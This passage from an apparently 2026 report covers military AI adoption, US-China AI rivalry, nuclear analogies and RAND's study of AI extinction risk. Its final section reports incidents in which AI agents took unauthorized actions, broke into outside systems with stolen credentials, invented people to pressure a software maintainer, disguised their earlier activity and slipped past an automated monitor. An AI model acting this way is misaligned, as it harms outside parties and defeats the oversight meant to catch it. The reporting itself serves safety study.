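With nobody left in the loop, the ten-hour cycle takes six minutes, and the force completes about 21 cycles in the time an opponent who kept people in charge completes one. A better model then helps a great deal, because a system that works 1,000 times faster makes the whole cycle 1,000 times faster. The claim of decisiveness is therefore much stronger if armed forces delegate nearly everything.

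Armed forces have reasons to keep people in charge. If the system is wrong one time in ten, the fully automated force makes about ten bad decisions in those ten hours, all unchecked. The force that kept people in charge gets about five recommendations, perhaps one of them bad, and has two hours to examine each. In practice, people may not examine them closely. In *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), a Texas National Security Review podcast interview, Horowitz describes automation bias, the habit of trusting a system more than its record justifies, such as treating one that is right 80% of the time as though it were right 95% of the time.

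Horowitz is also far less worried about an autonomous aircraft fighting at machine speed on a mission that people chose than about the commander of American forces in the Pacific letting an algorithm run a war with a large country, matching sensors and weapons to targets. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 current and former officials and other experts for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. Asked about the risks of military AI, 62% of respondents put decision cycles becoming too fast for human command among their top three.

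As a compromise, commanders can make their judgments before a battle by writing rules about what an automated system may attack, which the system then applies thousands of times. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that this works where people can define the conditions precisely. Missile defenses on ships already work somewhat like this, because an incoming missile leaves no time for people to deliberate. The danger is that the enemy does something the commanders did not anticipate when they wrote the rules.

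Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, doubts that people have as much control now as this discussion assumes. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he describes a president with half an hour to respond to a nuclear attack. Satellites detect the launch and models interpret the signals. The president probably understands neither, yet these machines may largely shape his decision.

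### American use in 2025 and 2026

The US military took up chatbots quickly. GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for generative AI, launched in December 2025 with 80,000 users, and Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, reported 1.5 million by June. Constantin calls these daily users, though other reports give similar numbers as totals. In September more than 2 million people used it in one week, according to Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. That is a large share of the department's roughly three million staff. But Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*, put the number of heavy users at only about half a million.

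Adoption-capacity theory would predict this. A chatbot costs little per person, and an officer can use one to draft a memo without anyone changing the chain of command. The numbers are much weaker evidence about whether AI has changed how the military fights.

Officials have also pushed the armed forces to adopt AI. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a Pentagon task force that has worked with units such as the 82nd Airborne Division. In November a senior official called AI a "fundamental requirement" in training cybersecurity staff, according to *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026).

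Security checks slowed adoption even for office work. The Pentagon added an OpenAI product to its approved tools on August 31, 2026, nearly four years after ChatGPT's public release. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reports that the approval followed months of security testing and covered only unclassified work. The Pentagon had meanwhile fallen out with Anthropic, another leading supplier, over how the military could use Claude.

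Ruzic (2026) says in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, a US Army War College article, that American and allied defense programs typically need five to ten years to take a weapon from concept to deployment, and that officials fix the requirements early. Even a five-year program that delivered its first system in December 2026 would have begun before ChatGPT existed. Ruzic also thinks buyers measure the wrong things. They reward accuracy, reliability and complete paperwork, and give too little weight to the cost of each effect on the battlefield and the time it takes to field an improvement.

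Respondents to the IST survey described similar obstacles when Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked what would help or hinder the military's use of AI:

- **Workforce (finding 20).** People came up most often. Respondents wanted a workforce that understands what AI can and cannot do, and said the government lacks enough of that expertise. One predicted that the military that learns fastest will win even if its AI is slightly worse.
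- **Data (finding 21).** Many thought scattered data was a bigger technical obstacle than computing power or talent. Military records sit in separate systems that often cannot exchange information, and classification rules make them harder to combine.
- **Acquisition and culture (finding 22).** About a quarter of the answers on constraints blamed slow, outdated procurement. A large group also blamed fear of failure, or "a culture that confuses caution with control".
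- **Leadership (finding 23).** Several respondents said success depends on whether leaders will reorganize, allow experiments and accept that some of them will fail.

These are themes from written answers, so they do not show which obstacle matters most. The report calls data the binding technical constraint and bureaucracy the binding constraint on adoption, but the two are hard to separate because bureaucracies decide who may share data. Still, the list fits the adoption-capacity argument well, since a better model would not by itself give a commander permission to combine two classified databases.

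Testing could slow the adoption of military AI or make it possible. Respondents complained that the government cannot check AI systems independently and must rely on the companies that sell them. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, who runs IST, write in the survey's foreword that military algorithms fail where data is dirtiest, testing falls short and stakes are highest. An army that skips testing will field AI sooner, but its soldiers may stop using it after the first serious failure, or keep trusting it when they should not.

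Training that is too shallow carries a similar risk. Horowitz describes a study with Kahn which found that people who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust it, while people who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much. Those who knew more were better at judging it. A department that has just introduced chatbots to two million people probably now has many users who know only a little about AI.

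### Rules are not keeping up

Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, argued in February 2026 that armed forces were adopting AI quickly while international cooperation on it was faltering. They were writing just after the third summit on responsible military AI, held in A Coruña, Spain. About 60 countries had endorsed the documents from each of the first two summits, in 2023 and 2024, but only 35 endorsed the one from A Coruña. The United States, China, Russia and Israel did not, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

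The rest of the year's evidence mostly supports them. Use of GenAI.mil grew about 25-fold in nine months, and combat units in Ukraine were updating AI-guided drones in less time than diplomats needed to schedule a meeting about them. The United States did change its position, too. The Biden administration issued its own declaration on responsible military AI in February 2023, whereas Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) describes the Trump administration's position as more isolationist.

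Counting signatures exaggerates the decline somewhat. The summit documents were never enforceable, and they mostly committed countries to sensible practices such as obeying the laws of war. China had already declined to endorse the 2024 document. A country can also have strict rules of its own without signing anything. Horowitz and Kahn's more practical worry is that armed forces are using these systems under differing national policies, or none, and cannot learn from one another's mistakes. They want middle powers such as the Netherlands and South Korea to continue the talks whether or not the United States and China take part.

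### War, rivals and slow institutions

One objection to the claim that armed forces absorb technology slowly is that they change quickly when they have to. Ukraine has a government program, Brave1, that moves commercial technology into combat within weeks. Ukrainian software developers work closely with the units that use their products and update them during the fighting. According to Ruzic, Ukrainian forces began using Bumblebee drones, which can steer themselves in the final part of an attack, by early 2025, and the drones had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by that spring.

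Russia also adapted: when operators report a problem with the Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target and explodes, the manufacturer can respond within weeks. Open-source trackers counted roughly 2,800 Lancet strikes by mid-2024. At $30,000 to $35,000 each, those drones cost less than $100 million in total, about the price of three American Reaper drones. Russia claims that 77.7% of Lancets hit their targets, but Ruzic concedes that secrecy makes the failure rate hard to verify.

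So the skeptics cannot assume that armed forces will always take decades to absorb new technology. But Ruzic doubts that a country at peace could copy Ukraine's system, because it depends on people accepting risks and broken rules that they would tolerate only if their country's survival were at stake. A war over Taiwan might also be too short for such learning, or might destroy the factories it needs, so armed forces that expect to adapt after the fighting starts may not get the chance.

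A rival might also absorb AI faster in peacetime. China's policy of military-civil fusion moves commercial technology into the armed forces through established channels. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* similarly argues that China's centralized system can draw civilian AI companies directly into military modernization. Ruzic adds that the Chinese military writer Wang Ronghui has developed a doctrine of "dissipative warfare", which aims to wear down an enemy's military, political and economic systems. As Ruzic reads it, the doctrine would exploit the time Western forces spend on human review. Chinese officers who believed this would want to remove people from the last 20% of the loop.

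The evidence that China is ahead is thin. Ruzic admits that China's institutions are opaque and that he relies on what outsiders can see, such as exercises and official publications. China has not fought a major war since 1979, and Goldfarb and Lindsay ask whether its army has the skill, flexibility and experience to make AI work in combat. A centralized state can order every unit to adopt a system, but it may also punish officers who report that the system doesn't work.

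Danzig accepts much of what the skeptics say about institutions and finds it alarming. He doubts the concept of AGI and describes AI as "spiky", meaning that it advances quickly at some tasks and slowly at others. But he thinks its effects could rival those of the rise of markets in Europe and arrive in less than a decade. He says the Pentagon is already awake to AI but needs "to get out of bed".

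His main example is cybersecurity. AI can find flaws in software, which lets defenders repair them or attackers exploit them. Whoever uses a new model first gains a large "but perishable" advantage, because others soon get similar models. Mythos set off an emergency over this kind of ability less than a year after the interview. An institution that takes five years to adopt new technology will miss all of these short-lived advantages, even if no single AI system is ever decisive.

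Danzig also blames the promise of AGI for some of the delay. In the 1990s, when he was pressing to vaccinate troops against anthrax, some officers on the Joint Staff preferred to wait for a vaccine against every biological threat. A scientist had to tell them that no such vaccine was coming. Danzig hears the same reasoning from people who see little point in fixing today's systems because they think AGI will change everything. Horowitz and Kahn share this concern, but Danzig's conclusion is more urgent because he expects delay to do harm within months or years.

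He doesn't expect the services to reform themselves. In business, most start-ups fail and the best replace older companies, but the armed services face no such competition from newcomers. He thinks civilian leaders must force change, working with officers who understand the technology, and promote people accordingly. In July 2025 he saw too little of this. The growth of GenAI.mil since then suggests that civilian pressure can spread a tool quickly, but it doesn't yet show that the Pentagon can reorganize around one.

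### Wars that technology does not decide

Some skeptics argue more broadly that most wars are limited and that better technology seldom settles them. In a limited war, at least one side seeks less than the other's destruction and holds back some of its strength. The United States had far better weapons than its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan, but lost both wars to opponents who could outlast it. With AI that found every target, the US government would still have had to decide how long the war in Afghanistan was worth fighting.

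A new technology can also fail to give either side an advantage when both have it. Horowitz notes that the machine gun favored attackers when only they had it, but helped produce the stalemate of the trenches once both armies did. Something similar may be happening in Ukraine, where both armies have adapted drones remarkably quickly and the war was still going on in August 2026. That fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's expectation that AI could make wars longer and less decisive. Voters may also tolerate a war for longer if AI lets their government fight while risking fewer soldiers.

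But technology does sometimes matter. Every major European power had railroads, rifles and the telegraph in the mid-nineteenth century, but Prussia was the first to work out how to use them together, and it defeated Austria in seven weeks in 1866. Ordinary wars are also a poor guide to the rare wars between great powers, where the claim that AI will be decisive matters most. Those who make that claim expect AI to let one state disarm another before it can respond, and a weaker country cannot outlast its enemy once it has been disarmed.

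## Why skeptics say AI is not like a nuclear weapon

The belief that one invention could give a country power over all its rivals owes much to the atomic bomb. People who expect AGI to be decisive often compare it to the bomb, and the comparison combines five claims: that there is a clear threshold to cross, that whoever crosses it first gains a decisive advantage, that the technology needs a scarce ingredient others can count, that a visible test reveals who has it, and that mutual fear then keeps the peace. Some of these claims were only partly true of nuclear weapons.

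### Two plans that borrow from nuclear history

On November 19, 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made 32 recommendations to Congress, the first of which was a Manhattan Project to reach AGI. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the commission expected AGI to "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". When Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners the following February, both political parties wanted to outcompete China, and neither Congress nor the Trump administration planned to regulate AI much.

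The Manhattan Project built something that no company was building, so the government paid for the factories, owned the uranium and kept the work secret. AI companies do not need that kind of help. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts American technology companies' planned AI spending at more than $800 billion a year, over twenty times the entire cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money. A government AI program would mainly add official control and secrecy, and the secrecy would give China more reason to fear the worst.

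*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, draws on a later period of nuclear history, the Cold War. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They compare a country that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Because no great power would accept the Aztecs' position, they expect states to sabotage any rival that seems close to a monopoly, by secretly spoiling the training of its models or by destroying its data centers. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked.

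Both plans assume that winning the race would be decisive, although the commission wants the United States to win it and MAIM implies that a country about to win risks being attacked.

### A threshold

A nuclear explosion has a physical threshold. Each atom that splits must cause, on average, more than one other atom to split. Manhattan Project scientists therefore knew what they were trying to achieve and could tell when they had achieved it.

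In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, a strategist at RAND, expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" rather than at a single moment, and in some fields long before others. The record of 2026 fits this view so far, since AI systems have settled famous conjectures but still fall short of an employer's standard for ordinary research.

The nearest equivalent to a nuclear chain reaction would be an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement in AI leads to another at least as large, even as good ideas become harder to find. METR's November report does not establish that the speedup at Anthropic can sustain itself, and nobody can reliably measure how close it is to doing so. Even a self-sustaining process might produce months of rapid progress, with no particular day on which a government could say its rival had passed a threshold.

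In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, argues that an unclear threshold can be more dangerous than a clear one, because governments are most likely to miscalculate while they cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She would therefore prefer AGI to arrive quickly, provided that governments could follow its progress. She cites the period from 1945 to 1962, when the superpowers' uncertainty about each other contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. But the Cuban crisis came thirteen years after the first Soviet nuclear test, so crossing the threshold did not end the danger. Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed itself is dangerous because companies that rush are tempted to skimp on safety.

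### What the first owner gains

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949. During those four years, the American monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from helping communists take power across eastern Europe or from blockading West Berlin. One reason is that the United States had only about ten bombs at the end of 1946. The monopoly mattered most against Japan, which was already losing the war and had no bomb of its own.

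America's main rivals today have nuclear weapons, which Fearon thinks would prevent AGI from being decisive against them. To conquer such a country safely, an attacker would have to destroy its nuclear weapons before it could use them, or stop every one it launched. Destroying them first would mean finding submarines, mobile launchers and buried warheads and hitting them all at nearly the same time, in an operation that nobody could rehearse in full.

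Suppose a country has 100 hidden launchers and AGI gives its enemy a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the enemy has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of destroying them all. At 99.9% per launcher, that rises to about 90%, which still leaves roughly one chance in ten that at least one launcher survives to retaliate. The country can lower the enemy's odds with decoys. Even if the enemy had a perfect missile shield, the country could smuggle bombs into the enemy's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

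Fearon concludes that a war between nuclear powers resembles an auction more than a wrestling match. The stronger side does not automatically win, because the weaker side can keep raising the risk of nuclear war if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea's economy is tiny, but its weapons make it very hard to invade. A country that grew enormously rich through AGI would face the same obstacle against a nuclear-armed rival.

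This is the skeptics' best argument against the claim that AGI would be decisive, and it does not depend on AGI being far away. But Fearon admits he has no good answer to an AGI that could brainwash a country's leaders, a scenario he considers fanciful. He also leaves aside the possibility that AI systems will act on their own goals, and his argument offers little reassurance to countries without nuclear weapons.

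### How long an American lead would last

China already has strong AI models, and published estimates of how many months it is behind the United States differ by a factor of about three or four. The Soviet Union's position in 1946 was easier to judge, at least in one sense, because it had no bomb.

Graylin, who has spent 35 years in technology businesses in both countries, gives the shortest estimate here. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tested the leading Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, gives a longer one. A Council on Foreign Relations article reports estimates from DeepSeek itself and from others.

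| Source | American lead | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Graylin | 2–3 months | Unspecified market data |
| DeepSeek | 3–6 months | Its own comparison of V4 with leading models |
| Estimates the Council on Foreign Relations cites | About 7 months | Other analysts' comparisons |
| CAISI | About 8 months | A set of benchmarks, using publicly released models |

The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which anyone can download. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Someone could use those results to argue that China was ahead, level or behind, depending on which US model they chose. Graylin also points out that four of the six most-used models on the service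 OpenRouter in April were Chinese, but low prices help to explain this, so it is weak evidence of which models are most capable.

Converting test scores into months can also mislead. If the best models gain half a point a month on a test, a model trailing by three points is six months behind, even though three points sounds small. When a test becomes too easy, all the models score near the top and the gap seems to vanish. State of AI, an annual report on the field, notes that Stanford's 2026 AI Index considered the performance gap effectively closed, which is hard to reconcile with CAISI's eight-month figure unless the two measured different things.

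The estimates also depend on the date and on which models count. The American lead jumps when an American company releases a new model and shrinks when a Chinese company responds. CAISI compared public models, but Anthropic and OpenAI made their December cryptography discoveries with unreleased models. The American lead may therefore be longer than eight months, unless Chinese companies are holding back equally strong models.

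Even an eight-month lead is only a sixth as long as the American nuclear monopoly. But a month's lead in AI can matter more than a month's lead did in the 1940s. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, as METR's data implied early in 2026, a developer eight months ahead has models that can handle tasks four times as long. Aschenbrenner expects an intelligence explosion to fit a decade of progress into a year, and at that pace an eight-month lead would amount to almost seven years of progress. Comparing durations is therefore good evidence against a lasting monopoly under present conditions, but it does not refute someone who expects progress to accelerate that much.

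The leading country would also have to use its advantage before losing it. Graylin notes that the Pentagon can take more than 12 months to certify a model for classified work, and cites reports that planners of American operations against Iran used a 20-month-old model. On that schedule, China would have matched a new American model before American commanders could use it. But a laboratory using its own model for AI research would avoid this delay.

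### An ingredient that inspectors can count

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to make. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, uses eight kilograms of plutonium as its rough benchmark for one bomb. Its inspectors can measure a country's stock and check whether any has gone missing.

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to plutonium. Making them requires machines from the Netherlands and factories concentrated in Taiwan and other parts of East Asia. In his Council on Foreign Relations interview, Mallaby argues that software can be regulated even though it crosses borders invisibly. Companies have to train the leading models on huge clusters of chips, which he calls "massive, visible, and regulatable".

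Others doubt that counting chips would reveal enough. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, observe that one model can draft a legal document in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon, with nothing for an inspector to see. They disclose that Claude wrote most of the section that makes this point. The section also describes how buyers get around American export controls. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers they had allegedly obtained by misstating the equipment's destination, and at least eleven Chinese organizations sought to use restricted chips through cloud services.

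Yet Dodge and Hochberg want stricter controls on chips, so they must think chips can be tracked to some extent. They distinguish controlling exports from policing a treaty. The United States and its allies can watch chips leave a factory, but China would have to let inspectors into its data centers before anyone could check what the chips were doing there.

Vaynman and Volpe, who study arms control, argue that governments would refuse such inspections because they would reveal too much. A visit to a nuclear power plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but AI is used throughout both the economy and the armed forces. An inspector who learned enough to verify a limit on military AI would also learn commercial secrets and military weaknesses. They call this the "dead zone" for arms control and consider an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed for general-purpose models. They propose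 that leading states and companies agree on markings or special hardware to distinguish military AI from civilian AI.

The comparison with plutonium weakens further after a company has trained a model, because a thief can copy the model and leave the original in place, which is impossible with plutonium. Chips still limit how many copies someone can run, so counting them remains useful.

### A test that others can see

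American aircraft picked up radioactive debris within days of the first Soviet test, and President Truman told the public less than a month later. However, tests have never been a perfect guide to whether a country has a working bomb. The United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without testing the design first, and South Africa built six bombs without an acknowledged test.

AI progress is harder to observe than a nuclear test, which can leave debris in the atmosphere. Satellites can spot a new data center but not a better algorithm. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivaled leading American systems at a much lower reported cost. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) notes that R1 surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations. According to Graylin, China's government had not known much about DeepSeek's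 innovations either.

Companies often make up for this by publicizing their breakthroughs. Vaynman and Volpe expect commercial incentives to keep most progress visible, and benchmark results show rivals roughly what a released model can do. But a company can keep a discovery quiet, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they told the US government about weaknesses in cryptography before telling the public. A state that took over its country's AI companies could make such secrecy routine, and a Manhattan Project for AGI would be a step in that direction.

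### Deterrence by sabotage

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), striking first was pointless because the victim could still retaliate. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would try to keep the peace by threatening to strike first. Mazarr thinks this reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, since each side would constantly be looking for the moment to attack.

He and two RAND colleagues found several other flaws in the plan:

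- **No clear red line.** Governments would have to decide when ordinary progress had become a bid for dominance.
- **Too many targets.** Neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.
- **An incentive to hurry.** A country that reached superintelligence before an attack could use it to prevent the attack.

Mueller, another RAND scholar, points out that a precise red line would also have a problem, because a rival could safely go right up to it. Quiet sabotage is hard to trace, which makes it hard to deter by threatening revenge. Mueller also notes that a country losing the race might welcome an exchange of sabotage, since the leader would lose the stronger AI program.

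Poor visibility would make false alarms common. AI Frontiers gives the example of American officials seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and mistaking it for a push toward superintelligence. Suppose a rival gets dangerously close to superintelligence in one year out of twenty. Its opponent's spies notice 90% of the time, but they also raise a false alarm in 10% of the safe years. Over twenty years, they would raise an average of 0.9 true alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two in three alarms would be false. Acting on a false alarm could start a war between nuclear powers.

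Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. On this view, MAIM is partly a prediction of what frightened governments will do anyway, and the task is to make the standoff safer. The original plan calls for better communication between rivals and remote data centers, where an attack would kill fewer civilians.

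Governments have sabotaged technology they feared. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm later damaged Iranian centrifuges. But neither country had nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program before it produced a bomb, but decided against it. These cases suggest that MAIM's prediction is plausible for covert sabotage but much less so for open strikes on a nuclear power, and they give no reason to think the result would be stable.

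RAND's own proposals apply a different lesson from the Cold War, that nuclear deterrence became steadier once each superpower had forces that could survive an attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China pledge not to attack each other's AI programs, while protecting, dispersing and hiding their own facilities. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly favors making the AI industry more resilient, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

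### Where nuclear history still helps

AI can increase nuclear danger even if it is not like a nuclear weapon. Russia developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defenses. Fearon expects a country to respond in similar ways if AI makes its nuclear forces easier to find, and some of those responses could be dangerous. Leaders who wrongly believed that AI was about to make their country's weapons useless could also be tempted to strike first. Fearon worries more that AI will help small groups make biological or chemical weapons.

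That worry resembles the one behind nuclear non-proliferation. Mallaby divides the Cold War's nuclear problem in two. The superpowers deterred each other through rough parity, while the IAEA and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty limited the spread of weapons to others. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons could have civilian nuclear technology if they accepted inspections. With that regime in mind, Mallaby proposes an agreement with China on dangerous AI models. He thinks American officials neglect the problem because they are preoccupied with beating China.

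Some objections to an "IAEA for AI" do not apply to a narrow version. Suppose the United States and China agreed that their companies would not publish models that could carry out major cyberattacks. Nobody would need to inspect a military laboratory to catch a violation, because everyone can see a published model. The agreement would not prevent anyone from stealing models, and its benefits would probably be temporary. Graylin reports that a phone can already run small models about as capable as the best ones of a year earlier, so abilities that governments restrict today may soon be cheap to reproduce.

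Dodge and Hochberg would object that China might sign such an agreement and then cheat, as they say the Soviet Union often did. They also note that technology and training from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's program to share civilian nuclear technology, sometimes ended up in weapons programs. These are reasons to avoid agreements that require sharing technology or trusting secret promises, but a ban on publication requires neither. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) draws a more hopeful lesson from the same period in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, where he cites the agreements that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis and calls for a new détente based on AI arms control.

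The skeptics' objections leave little support for a Manhattan Project for AI that assumes a clear finish line and a lasting monopoly. They also refute the claim that threats of sabotage would keep the peace as mutually assured destruction did, and they suggest that broad inspections of military AI would be unworkable. The case for controls on advanced chips and agreements not to publish dangerous models still holds, because chips are scarce and publication is visible. But the skeptics have not shown that governments will act as though the nuclear analogy were false. A government that believes its rival is about to gain the equivalent of a nuclear monopoly could start a war even if it is mistaken.

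## Whether AI could kill everyone

Arguments about which country would gain most from AGI depend on someone staying in control of it, but the claim that AI could cause human extinction does not. Three RAND researchers, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, tested that claim in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025). They concluded that AI would have great difficulty killing every human, but they could not show that it was impossible.

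### RAND's test

The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, started out skeptical. They hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that a single convincing scenario would have proved them wrong, so they tried to construct one.

They took three dangers that people often call existential and worked out what an AI would have to do to kill everyone with each. A global catastrophe or the collapse of society did not count. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. This made the problem manageable, because they could work from facts such as the number of warheads without having to guess at the motives of a machine that does not exist.

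| Threat | RAND's conclusion | Main obstacle for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way to cause extinction | Too few weapons to kill everyone |
| Pathogens | Likelihood unknown, but extinction possible | Communities that isolate themselves |
| Climate-altering gases | A true extinction threat, but AI's role is unclear | Large-scale production that nobody notices |

The team expected some people to survive even if an AI fired all of the more than 12,000 warheads that the nine nuclear states own. The weapons could not hit everyone directly or contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. But the team did not rule out AI starting a nuclear war, and it considered three ways this might happen: a government could give AI a part in launch decisions, an AI could deceive the people who make them, or an AI could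 take control without permission.

Ordinary global warming, even if AI accelerated it, would leave some places habitable, but much more potent greenhouse gases might not. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report as calling this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The researchers may have found the counterexample they were looking for, but they kept the hypothesis because they could not say what AI would contribute to such a plot.

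The hypothesis also survived because the word "conclusively" puts the burden of proof on anyone who sees a danger. The same evidence would also have failed to refute the opposite hypothesis, that nobody can show conclusively that humanity is safe from AI. The study is good evidence that extinction would be hard to bring about, but examining three scenarios cannot establish that no dangerous scenario exists.

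### How many survivors are enough

Vermeer gives the example of a pathogen that kills 99.99% of people. In a world of 8 billion, that leaves

8,000,000,000 × (1 − 0.9999) = 800,000 survivors

The team thought a few thousand people could eventually rebuild the human population. To leave only 4,000 survivors, an attack would have to kill all but one in every two million people.

| Share killed | Survivors worldwide | Survivors in a city of one million |
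|---|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million | 100,000 |
| 99% | 80 million | 10,000 |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | 100 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 | 1 |

A worldwide count of survivors can be misleading, because survivors also have to find one another and feed themselves, which a hundred people scattered across an otherwise empty city may not manage. Communities that the disease never reaches matter more. In 1918, American Samoa closed its ports and had no deaths from the influenza pandemic, while neighboring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people. The RAND team saw such communities as the main obstacle to extinction by disease, since an AI would have to find some other way to kill them.

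The RAND report also gives two reasons why the arithmetic may understate the risk. An attacker could combine several methods, so no single method would have to be almost perfect. A small surviving population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so extinction could come later even if enough people survived at first.

### Four things an AI would need

From the three scenarios, the team derived four requirements:

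1. **An objective.** The AI would have to aim at extinction.
2. **Physical control.** It would need to operate key systems, such as weapons or factories.
3. **Persuasion and concealment.** It would have to get people to help and hide its actions for long enough to succeed.
4. **Independence.** It would have to keep running after the people who maintain it had died.

The team concluded that an AI lacking any of these four capabilities would fail. A more capable AI would probably be better at the last three together, so their chances shouldn't be treated as independent. If all four were independent and each had a one in ten chance, the chance of an AI having them all would be one in 10,000. If the last three always arrived together, with a one in ten chance, the chance of all four would be one in 100. RAND gives no such numbers, and Vermeer accepts that somebody could build an AI with all four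 capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

When RAND published its study, there was little evidence from outside experiments of how AI agents behave when they deceive people or enter systems without permission, but there was some a year later.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran hacking exercises 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of those runs, some aimed at real people and organizations. Agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure a volunteer into accepting it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting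 harm.

Anthropic described four other incidents in September. Its models had broken into outside systems during security exercises. They had been told they had no internet access, but a setup error had connected them. OpenAI also had a serious incident, an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, by OpenAI, attributes the intrusion to models that resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

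The incidents mostly support the skeptics on the first requirement, an objective. Anthropic found no evidence in its four cases of any goal beyond the assigned task, and AISI likewise thinks its agents deceived people to complete the exercise. Nothing suggests any of them aimed to kill anyone. But a person could supply the objective. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, believed the world was about to end and tried to acquire weapons of mass destruction.

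An agent also doesn't need a harmful goal to do harm. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models.

The evidence on physical control is weaker. In the worst of Anthropic's cases, 15 outside systems installed a malicious package that the model had published, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. This weakens the assumption that an AI can enter only the systems people connect it to. But none of these cases involved control of a factory, a power grid or a weapon, and nuclear launch systems are far better protected than a public software library.

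The agents' attempts at persuasion and concealment should worry skeptics most about the incidents, though the agents were not very good at either. When someone publicly challenged the AISI agent's code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Its use of an anonymity network then set off an alarm. AISI shut everything down within about an hour, but the unauthorized activity had begun three days earlier. The institute says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented success.

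Anthropic's agents did not try to hide, yet the company did not notice one of the January break-ins until August. An AI may need little skill at concealment if nobody is monitoring it. Anthropic also found that one type of automated monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the whole environment as simulated. Still, the gas scenario would require an AI to hide industrial production from many governments, which is much harder than escaping notice on a laboratory's own computers.

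The incidents provide no evidence that AI can operate without people. The agents ran on computers that people powered, repaired and could switch off. RAND expected the infrastructure that AI depends on to fail once enough people had died, because somebody has to maintain power lines and replace broken parts. An AI would need robots that could mine materials, build chips and repair one another before it could do without people. This is the skeptics' best reason for thinking that extinction is not an immediate danger, but it is less reassuring if an AI could wait until such robots exist.

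### Whether the agents knew the targets were real

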